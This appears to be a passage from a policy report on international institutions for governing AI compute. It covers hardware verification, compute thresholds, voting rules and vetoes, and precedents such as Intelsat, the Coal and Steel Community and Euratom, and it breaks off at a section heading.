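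Belfield's institutions would let frontier training continue under supervision, whereas the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop it. The choice between them depends largely on whether a regulator could recognise a safe training run. If the main danger is that criminals or hostile states will misuse a model, a careful developer at a secure site may deserve a licence. Scher and colleagues say nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. If they are right, a licence would give very little assurance of safety. They concede that their agreement gives up useful AI and currently has no political backing, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

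### Which checks are ready

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related measures by how close they are to use. The table lists the main checks and omits enforcement measures such as export controls. A few appear at more than one level in his full list because they have simpler and more ambitious versions.

| Readiness | Checks |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection; power metering; cloud companies' billing records; analysis of trade data |
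| Needs engineering | Chip registers; locating chips by signal delay; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments have approved it |

Power metering is easy because utilities already do it, but a meter can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation. A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, because signals can't travel faster than light. If the correct reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Setting up and running this location system for several years might cost less than $1 million.

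In a proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector would repeat the training between two of them to check whether the result matches the later copy. Researchers have designed such methods but have not yet made them secure and efficient enough for a frontier model.

Ansari concludes that the measures a treaty most needs are the least mature. On-chip counting, for example, might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the new hardware everywhere. Ansari rates inspection and power metering as both ready and well suited to a treaty. A treaty could start with those, but a resident inspector may see far more of a company's or an army's secrets than a counter on a chip would. The ratings are his own judgement, based on the published literature.

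Verification doesn't always have to be perfect. In the earlier example of ten countries, each gained 2 by letting developers train risky models. Suppose cheating would now cost a country 8 if inspectors caught it, perhaps because it would lose its supply of chips. Cheating stops paying once

8 × chance of being caught > 2,

which means a chance above 25 per cent. Ansari has something similar in mind when he says that monitoring hardware should leave evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and need not make tampering impossible. But deterrence of this kind assumes that the world can tolerate an occasional violation. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could be fatal, so they need checks that catch nearly every attempt in time to stop it.

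### When the same model needs less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations each year. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. After a little more than two and a half years it would fall below 10²⁴, the level above which the draft agreement prohibits training. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, which would put that point at about four years.

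Compute thresholds may already be missing important models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A rule that starts at 10²⁶, like Belfield's, would not have covered those models. The EU's threshold would still apply to any that took more than 10²⁵.

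The threshold could be lowered regularly in response, as the draft agreement allows, but the rule would then cover more and more people. If the draft's limit of 16 H100s fell sixfold each year, it would be below three after one year and below a single H100 after two. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. This protects the thresholds but controls what scientists may study and publish, with an exemption for work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

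Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. This makes sense if the main danger comes from the most advanced models, where new abilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against would usually appear first. But some abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, might be dangerous whoever has them. To cover those, the threshold would have to fall as models need less compute to reach them.

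Another reply is to regulate clusters. A developer with efficient algorithms and a large cluster can train a better model than one with only the algorithms, and Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limits on large clusters could therefore slow the leading developers, including their search for better algorithms, even when no single training run crosses a threshold. They would do less to stop a developer from matching last year's best models with a small cluster.

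Ansari recommends adding tests of what models can do. Tests would also help because a model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers, which no training threshold can account for. But tests usually come after training, when the weights already exist. A compute threshold may be most useful for helping regulators choose which training runs to examine first.

### Who supports such a body

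Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said this in May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, and named the IAEA as a possible model. The body could grow out of links between the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and similar institutes abroad. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

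In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Like the Secure Chips Agreement, the forum would offer access in exchange for compliance, but that access would include OpenAI's own product. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the design, though that doesn't make the design bad.

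The broadest support from governments came on 21 September, when the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement initiated by Finland and Norway. Other signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. (Some reports gave 21 or 22 countries, possibly because the statement lists 22 names, two of them Finnish.) The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

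The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. They don't mention compute or propose that the institution license or prohibit anything. Their proposal is therefore much closer to Belfield's agency in its early years than to the draft agreement.

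Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would personally prefer a UN body like the IAEA but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also made the comparison to the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in a speech at the UN that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

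More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

One critic, Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told a news agency that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Ansari cites a more basic objection from the scholar Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require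 unrealistic control over computing in general.

Mueller's objection is strongest against rules for small clusters and weakest against rules for sites that draw as much power as a city. Spielkamp is right that courts can act sooner than a new agency, at least against companies that do business in their jurisdiction. But a European fine wouldn't stop a secret military project in the United States or China, or help either government find out whether the other had one.

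## Membership, votes and vetoes

In September 2026, 20 governments asked UN members to explore an institution for frontier AI but left its form open. This avoided a dispute over voting power, because the form determines which members can outvote others. A government that would admit inspectors from a body it helps run may refuse inspectors from one its rivals control.

### Five choices in a charter

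In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue that institutions differ because states design them deliberately to serve their own goals. They group the design choices into five categories. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the institution covers. Centralisation is how many shared tasks a single body performs, from collecting information to enforcing rules. Control is how members make decisions, especially how many votes each has and whether a minority can block. Flexibility is how the institution handles surprises, through escape clauses or renegotiation of the whole agreement.

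"The Rational Design of International Institutions" contains 16 conjectures, each linking one feature of a problem to one design choice. The conjecture about inequality is that members who contribute more will get more control. They may contribute money, or their participation may be essential to the institution's survival. Other members concede the extra control to keep these members in, as when the founders of the United Nations gave five countries a veto in the Security Council.

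The effect of uncertainty depends on what states are unsure about. If they can't see what others are doing, such as secretly training a model, they need a central body to collect information. If they don't know how things will turn out, such as how dangerous next year's models will be, they will want revisable terms, and vetoes or large-majority requirements to protect them from bad decisions. If they doubt each other's motives, they can set entry conditions that only a sincere applicant would bother to meet.

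All of these apply to compute, so the theory predicts unequal votes, some blocking power for smaller members, central inspection and a date for renegotiation.

The theory is less helpful on membership, where two conjectures conflict. Koremenos and colleagues expect a small group when members have strong reasons to cheat, because each extra member makes enforcement harder. They expect a large group when members disagree mainly about who gets what, because more members make more trades possible. Cheating is the main problem for a body that restricts dangerous training, and distribution is the main problem for one that shares out scarce compute, so a body that did both would have reasons to be both small and large. One possible solution is to widen the scope of the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to countries that gave up weapons, and Belfield's plan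 would similarly reward compliance with chips.

The theory's 16 conjectures can conflict, so almost any charter will fit some of them. This makes the theory more useful as a checklist for designing a charter than for predicting what one will contain.

### The cost of deadlock and the cost of losing

The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, think every existing voting system is unsatisfactory. They blame the great powers less than the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

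*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, summarises an account of voting rules based on two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough members to agree, and they rise with the size of the majority required. Exploitation costs are what members lose when others outvote them, and they fall as the required majority grows. Unanimity protects every member from being outvoted but lets any member block a decision.

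Posner and Sykes predict that members with similar interests will accept smaller majorities, since they have less to fear from each other. They predict the same of members who give more weight to the future, as richer states tend to do, because a state that loses today's vote can expect to win later ones. On this reasoning, Canada, Japan and South Korea could run a shared compute reserve by simple majority, while an agency that inspects both the United States and China would need near-unanimity.

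Weighted voting, in which members have different numbers of votes, suits a body that would achieve little without its strongest members. It makes those members more willing to join but exposes weaker ones to exploitation. Forethought adds that compliance tends to be lower under weighted voting. Forethought's survey was informal, taking about 20 hours and drawing partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking. It cites a dataset of 266 organisations, of which about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity.

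Members often avoid voting. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus. Voting rules still matter in bodies that decide by consensus if a vote follows when talks fail, because all the members know who would win it.

Posner and Sykes suggest a theoretical alternative, quadratic voting, in which the number of credits a member uses on an issue is the square of the number of votes it casts. A member with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or one vote on each of a hundred. Kenya, for example, could use nearly all its credits on access to chips and ignore technical standards for cooling. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon.

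### A council of five

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose a compute body has five members with 52, 20, 12, 10 and 6 votes. If decisions need more than half the votes, the member with 52 decides everything and the other four can't change the result.

If the requirement is raised to 67 votes, P can block any proposal, because the other four members have only 48 votes, but it needs 15 more votes to pass one. Q can supply these alone. Without Q, P needs two of R, S and T. Any two are enough, since even S and T together have 16 votes.

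The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. It counts the winning coalitions in which a member is decisive, meaning the coalition would lose if that member left. Five members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. The table shows how many win under different rules and how often each member is decisive.

| A decision needs | Winning coalitions | P | Q | R | S | T |
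|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 votes | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 votes | 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 69 votes | 11 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 67 votes and four of the five members | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All five members | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 67 votes, R, S and T have equal power, although R has twice as many votes as T. If votes follow contributions, R is paying twice as much as T for the same influence. With a threshold of 69, S and T can no longer help P without a third partner, and R becomes three times as powerful as either. R's negotiators should therefore care a great deal about a two-vote change in the threshold.

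Adding a head count, as in the second-to-last row, makes Q, R, S and T equally powerful regardless of what they paid, and cuts P's share of all decisive positions from 55 to 29 per cent. But only five coalitions can then pass anything, which is the decision cost that Posner and Sykes describe.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in real councils they aren't. If T depends on P for chips and always votes with it, the pair has 58 votes and needs only one of the other three members. Q then has no more power than S, which has half as many votes. The index also leaves out what happens outside the council, such as P's threat to leave and take its data centres with it.

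### Votes by use and votes by payment

Intelsat, the satellite network that governments set up in 1964, based votes on use. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. The founders estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. If a compute body based votes on use, its members would have a similar argument about whether a Chinese company's work on rented machines in Malaysia counts as Chinese, Malaysian or, if Amazon operates the machines, American.

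A limit on later members' votes meant that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the Americans needed the support of at least one European member. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch, but they could not prevent it if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it.

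These rules secured American control while giving the allies some influence. The Europeans accepted them because they lacked the technology for a rival system and because the agreement was temporary. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites.

Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously in practice. The design's unequal votes, protection for smaller members and planned renegotiation also fit the predictions of Koremenos and colleagues well. Countries that use little AI would object to copying this design, because they would have few votes until they could afford more compute. The United States might object to the second stage, because it would know from the start that it was due to lose its majority.

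The European Union has half the votes on the governing board of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and the participating states share the other half. A majority requires more than half the votes, so neither side can commit the other's money without some support from it. A large contributor such as Germany might still complain, since it pays through both the EU budget and its own, and smaller states can outvote it within the states' half. The model is also hard to copy elsewhere. Canada, Japan and South Korea, for example, have no common government that could hold half the votes.

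### A majority for the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows from Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and they would ban frontier training outside the project. Votes would follow equity:

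| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree to stop training frontier models | 10% |
| Other governments and companies that buy in | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

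Forethought gives the United States a majority because it considers anything less politically infeasible. It thinks the likely alternative is American domination with no formal role for other countries. The two-thirds rules are meant to stop any one country from controlling a superintelligent system. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. This safeguard seems wise, because voting rights would be worth little to a country like the Netherlands if American soldiers controlled the data centres.

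The head count does more to restrain the United States than the two-thirds vote does. Companies could own equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, and the threshold applied only to shares that carry votes, the American share would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent,

which is over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree. And if governments bought all the shares instead, the nine founders could still pass anything they agreed on with 52 + 15 = 67 per cent, without asking the buyers.

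Countries that only promised to stop training would get very little control. Half of their 10 per cent would be split equally, so with 180 such countries each would get about 0.03 per cent from that half. The other half would be divided according to population. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board, which would exclude nearly all of them.

China would probably reject a project that invited it to buy shares but not to be a founder. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, and that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The American government might also refuse, since it already has most of the compute and doesn't need anyone's vote. Forethought replies that the other founders could bargain as a group, for instance by threatening to withhold lithography machines. The threat is credible only if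 they would accept American retaliation, and they all rely on American chips.

### A council of two, fifteen or every member

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement against superintelligence, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The council could let other countries join its debates but not vote. Its members would also pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues leave open whether to add members later, and argue that a small council can change the rules faster.

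Neither superpower could outvote the other, so each would have reason to join. All other countries would bear what Posner and Sykes call exploitation costs. India, for example, would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s to a body in which it had no vote. It might still sign under pressure, because countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips.

A double veto is also risky because compute thresholds must be lowered regularly as training becomes more efficient. The technical body's director-general could tighten the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing. Under the current wording of the article on the council, either could also refuse to approve a challenge inspection, even of its own sites. Each would then have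 to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft protects.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, from another draft treaty with the same purpose, by contrast gives no country a veto. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. Each member has one vote, so eight could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over that country's objection. This would make inspections much harder to obstruct, but it would also make the United States and China unlikely to sign.

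China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives every member a seat on its council. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If the 29 original signatories were the only members, a quorum would be 20. If only 20 members attended and all of them voted, 14 votes, fewer than half the membership, could bind all 29.

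The numbers could be much smaller at first, because the treaty takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that two members would then form a quorum and that one vote in favour could settle a matter. A two-thirds majority of two votes requires both, so one vote is enough only if the other member abstains. His broader worry is reasonable, since three members could adopt the financial rules that dozens of later members inherit.

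China gives up little by offering equal votes in WAICO, because the organisation has no power over anyone's chips. If it gained that power, China would have the same reason as the United States to want more than one vote.

### Contribution, population or one vote each

The three usual ways of distributing votes would give very different results for compute. The table uses the estimates of AI compute given earlier, approximate populations, and the UN's 193 members.

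| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | About 75% | 10–15% | Under 5% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 5–6% |
| Number of states | 0.5% | 0.5% | 14% |

If votes were allocated in proportion to compute, the United States alone would have a two-thirds majority. Supporters of votes by contribution reply that those who supply the machines bear the consequences of bad decisions about them, and will leave if others can give the machines away. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, threatening to cut American payments to the United Nations unless votes on the budget were proportional to contributions. The drawback of allocating votes this way is that countries with compute would get the votes and could use them to keep the compute.

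The case for weighting votes by population is partly about fairness. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) points out that a typical international decision affects more people in a large state than in a small one. It also gives a practical reason for large states to have more votes: they may otherwise participate less or try to undo decisions behind the scenes. But this practical reason applies to powerful states rather than populous ones, so it would justify extra votes for the United States more readily than for Bangladesh. Weighting votes by population also doesn't necessarily give people a voice, because the votes go to governments, some of them unelected.

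Treaties normally give each state one vote (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024, *Voting rights in treaties*). This rule reflects the legal equality of states and protects small countries, which would have little influence under either of the other rules. It also favours regions with many states. The 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement lets a regional organisation cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty (European Union, *Art. 25 Right to vote*). On the same terms, the EU could have 27 votes in a compute treaty, while the United States would have one.

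Equal votes help only the countries that use them. Of the 104 parties to the new treaty on marine life in the high seas, 22 are African, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*. Some decisions under the treaty need three-quarters of the votes. If every party votes, blocking one takes 27 votes, five more than Africa has. If the 32 African states still outside the treaty joined, Africa would have 54 of 136 votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters or two-thirds majority.

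A blocking minority is less attractive to states that want change. In August 2026 the African Group asked for simple-majority voting under a proposed UN tax convention (Pinner 2026, *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions*). The same governments might want a simple majority in a body that shares out compute, where they need others to give something up, but a high threshold in a body that restricts what they may build.

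Existing organisations often mix the three principles. The International Monetary Fund distributes about 5 per cent of its votes equally and the rest according to a formula based mainly on the size of each economy. The Council of the EU can pass most laws with 55 per cent of the member states if they represent 65 per cent of the population. The World Bank's investment-insurance agency adjusts votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. The International Seabed Authority groups states by interest and requires each group's consent for some decisions.

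A compute body could use such groups for chip producers, countries that host data centres, and countries that only rent. Each group would have a veto to protect it from the other two, but any of the three could then block a decision. The seabed example isn't encouraging, because the United States never joined, which Forethought attributes to the lack of weighted voting.

### Companies, Taiwan and states without compute

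Five companies own most of the world's AI compute and know more about it than any ministry, which is a strong reason to include them in meetings. Letting them vote also has a precedent, since the private company Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat. The International Labour Organization goes further and gives employers and workers in each country votes separate from their government's.

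But all five companies are American, so giving each a vote would add five American votes to the US government's. In an inspection body, the companies would also help decide whether they themselves are inspected. Forethought's proposal to let companies invest without voting avoids that conflict of interest and makes the project more acceptable to governments. A large investor can still influence a project, though, by threatening not to fund the next training run. WAICO also accepts money from companies, but only if the council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

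Taiwan makes nearly all the world's AI chips, so by Koremenos and colleagues' reasoning it should have a great deal of control over any body that tracks them. But most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its territory. Giving Taiwan a seat could drive away China, the body's second most important member. Forethought would exclude Taiwan from the founding members to make China more likely to join, but would let Taiwan apply later. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

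That arrangement would give inspectors access to the factories without giving Taiwan any say in the rules. Taiwan might agree, since it depends on American protection, but the United States would then control its leverage. Another model is the World Trade Organization, which admits separate customs territories as well as states. Taiwan has been a full member since 2002, shortly after China joined. China accepted this for trade when it badly wanted to join, but might not accept it for chips, which have far greater military value.

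The objection to admitting states without compute is that they would vote on machines they neither own nor pay for. They could demand a large share of the capacity or sell their votes to a patron, and every additional member makes agreement slower. Many existing bodies screen their members. Of the 15 AI governance bodies and instruments that Guey and colleagues compared, four were open to all states, and the other 11 restricted entry by shared values, capability, region or invitation.

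Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI can't be governed by a few countries or companies and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." States without compute rely on models that others control, and a dangerous model would harm them wherever it was trained. A state with no accelerators today could also weaken the rules from outside by hosting a cluster for a developer who wanted to avoid inspection.

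A member's powers can differ between parts of an organisation. Intelsat's permanent agreement gave each country one vote in its assembly, but on the board that ran the network, votes were weighted by investment share. A compute agency could let all its members set the budget and general rules, and leave inspections, where secrecy and speed matter more, to a smaller council.

Small states may accept such a council if they can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses where members could be outvoted than where decisions had to be unanimous. They regard the right to leave as insurance for weak states. That right would offer little protection in an agency whose members lose their supply of chips on the day they withdraw.

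## Delegated powers, review, emergencies and exit

Votes in a compute body matter only to the extent that the body has power to act. The charter initially sets its powers, but judges may later interpret them more broadly, an emergency may require decisions that nobody foresaw, and a member that hosts the machines may stop cooperating.

### Whether a charter can be a constitution

Lawyers often call an organisation's founding treaty its constitution. The name fits best when the treaty goes beyond an exchange of promises between states by creating lasting organs, giving them powers of their own, limiting those powers, and providing for review and amendment.

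The draft agreement against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues has most of these features. It creates a council and a technical body, defines their powers, and schedules a review conference every three years. It is weaker on independent review. Complaints about a country's conduct go to the two-member executive council, and the draft creates no court to overrule the council. The United States and China can amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

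Under a constitution, members also can't quietly take back the powers they have given. In *Case 7/71* (1971), a dispute with France over nuclear fuel, the European Court of Justice held that the member states had transferred real powers to permanent institutions and could recover them only if the treaty expressly said so.

The German jurist Dieter Grimm argued in 1995 that a constitution in the full sense comes from the people it governs, rather than from governments, as a treaty does. He doubted that Europeans yet shared the press, parties and public debate through which a people forms its will. Jürgen Habermas replied that common democratic institutions could help to create that debate. His reply is of little use to a compute body, which would have no voters. Grimm's view therefore seems right about such a body's legitimacy, though a charter can still divide and limit power even if it does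 not come from a people.

### Powers the charter does not mention

An international organisation has only the powers its members confer on it, but they may confer some without writing them down. In 1948 assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, a United Nations mediator. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, since the UN Charter has no provision on this.

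The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) concluded that the UN could bring an international claim when someone harmed its staff. The court reasoned that the members had given the UN organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it. The UN could not perform those tasks if 58 foreign ministries had to act together each time one of its staff was harmed. It must therefore have the powers essential to its duties, which it receives "by necessary implication". The court had no doubt that the UN could also claim against a member for damage to its own property.

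The American judge Green Hackworth dissented in part. He wanted to derive implied powers only from powers the Charter expressly grants, because an organisation with broad purposes could otherwise justify almost anything. The court itself set a limit in 1996, when it held that the World Health Organization could not ask it whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The organisation's task was to deal with the effects on health, which are the same whether or not the use is lawful.

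Suppose a charter tells a compute agency to inspect declared data centres and to "prevent dangerous training". The agency could probably request electricity records, since it can't check the declarations without them. It is much less clear whether it could disable a suspicious cluster remotely. Under the court's reasoning, someone could argue that this power is essential to prevention, while Hackworth would have looked for an express power. A government that opposes remote shutdown should therefore read the clause on the agency's purposes as carefully as the list of its powers.

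The agency would also need immunity from legal process, so that a host country could not control it through lawsuits and search warrants. This immunity comes mostly from treaties, such as a 1946 convention that protects the UN's property from lawsuits, searches and confiscation wherever it is. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that a UN expert, Param Cumaraswamy, had immunity for what he said in an interview, according to the announcement reprinted in Kentucky YMCA's *Advisory Case ICJ KUNA 2020* (2020). Companies in Malaysia, his own country, had sued him for defamation. An inspector who reported a hidden data centre would want the same protection.

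Immunity can leave people with nowhere to sue. If the agency shut down a hospital's cluster by mistake, a local court could not order it to pay. The 1946 convention requires the UN to offer other ways of settling private claims, but the UN refused to consider claims from Haitians after its peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010. A compute charter could avoid this by creating a claims tribunal and giving it deadlines.

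### The High Authority for coal and steel

The best precedent for common control of a strategic industry is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up in 1952. Coal and steel were the materials of war, and the founders hoped that sharing control would make another war between France and Germany impossible. A nine-member High Authority ran the Community and was not allowed to take instructions from any government.

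The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had direct power over companies, which few treaties allow. It could tax coal and steel production, fine companies, block mergers and lend money. It could also limit production in a "manifest crisis" of falling demand, but only with the consent of a Council of national ministers. If a problem arose that the treaty didn't cover, the High Authority could act with the Council's unanimous consent, so governments did not leave it entirely to judges to decide which powers the treaty implied.

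The crisis power depended heavily on that consent. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up at the mines, the High Authority asked to declare a manifest crisis, and the Council refused. In 1980 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, got the Council's consent to limit steel production. The power then proved hard to give up, and the limits lasted until 1988.

Companies as well as governments could challenge the High Authority's decisions in the Community's court. They had one month to sue, and a decision normally stayed in force while the court considered the case. The court could annul a decision if the High Authority had lacked the power to make it, ignored an essential procedure, broken the treaty or misused its powers. It had much less freedom to question the High Authority's economic judgement.

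One such case, brought by the Italian steelmaker Meroni, would matter to any body that relies on technical experts. The High Authority had let two organisations in Brussels run a scheme that used a levy on steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni challenged its bill, and in 1958 the court annulled the bill, partly because the High Authority had not given proper reasons and partly because it had handed too much discretion to bodies outside the treaty. A compute agency under a similar court could pay a company to count chips but could not let the company decide which training runs were dangerous.

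A body like the High Authority would be harder to set up for compute. The six countries were neighbours with their own coal or steel industries, and none was as dominant in those industries as the United States is in AI. The United States would have to let an international body tax and fine American companies such as Amazon.

### Euratom's rights over nuclear fuel

The same six countries created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which began work in 1958. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives its Supply Agency an option to buy ores and nuclear fuels produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude contracts to supply such materials, including imports. The article also prohibits practices meant to give some users a privileged position. An equivalent agency for compute could buy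 any accelerator made in a member country and would have to sign every contract for a foreign one.

The founders expected uranium to be scarce, but it turned out to be plentiful. From 1960, users could negotiate purchases of natural uranium themselves and send the contract to the Agency. Unless the Agency objected within eight days, it was treated as having concluded the contract. France later told the European Court of Justice that the Agency had never rejected a contract and had become a formality. The Commission answered that the Agency still set general conditions, surveyed demand and won better terms.

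Both sides agreed that the United States had a monopoly on enriched uranium for export. According to France, buyers never bought it under a joint contract because the American seller required the user's name and intended use for each purchase. American export controls on advanced chips also depend on who will use the computing, so a joint buyer of chips might face the same problem.

France bought and sold nuclear material without telling the Agency, including 3,555 kilograms of enriched uranium from Germany. It argued that the supply rules had lapsed. Under the treaty, the Council could confirm the rules after seven years, and if it did not, new ones should replace them. The seven years ended in 1964, but the Council neither confirmed nor replaced the rules. In its 1971 judgment, the court held that the old rules remained in force until the Council adopted new ones.

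The Agency therefore kept its rights but used them unevenly. A 2002 European Parliament working paper, *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty*, concluded that the Agency had apparently never exercised its option or used any of its capital. It also found that the Community had never implemented the key provisions on its ownership of nuclear material. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*, however, describes the Agency as using both rights since it began. The 2002 account looks more reliable for the period it covers, because it addresses the Agency's record rather than its role.

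The right to conclude contracts has had more effect. Under the rules that Lexaris reproduces, a contract is void unless the Agency signs it. In the 1990s the Agency tried to limit imports from Russia to keep cheap material from distorting the market. Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a German nuclear company, objected to the Agency's handling of a uranium contract, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected the complaint. The company then went to the courts, which decided the final appeal in 1999. By 2002 the judges had supported the Agency's import policy in several cases. Users can still appeal to the Commission, but the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency* reports that the Commission has confirmed the Agency's decisions in the few appeals so far.

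Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the EU a new reason to use this power. World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia* reported a Commission plan to restrict new contracts with Russian suppliers that need the Agency's signature. The Commission then decided to deal with Russian gas first, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and in early 2026 it still had no date for the nuclear proposal (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The Agency can refuse to sign contracts, but reactors still need fuel. Deliveries of Russian enrichment services rose from 2.45 million units in 2024 to 2.735 million in the next annual count, although Russia's market share fell, according to Agency figures cited by S&P Global.

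An agency for compute would start under the opposite market conditions, because advanced chips are scarce. Its signature would matter from the first day, and the members with the best private access to chips would lose the most from a rule of equal access.

### Acting first and answering later

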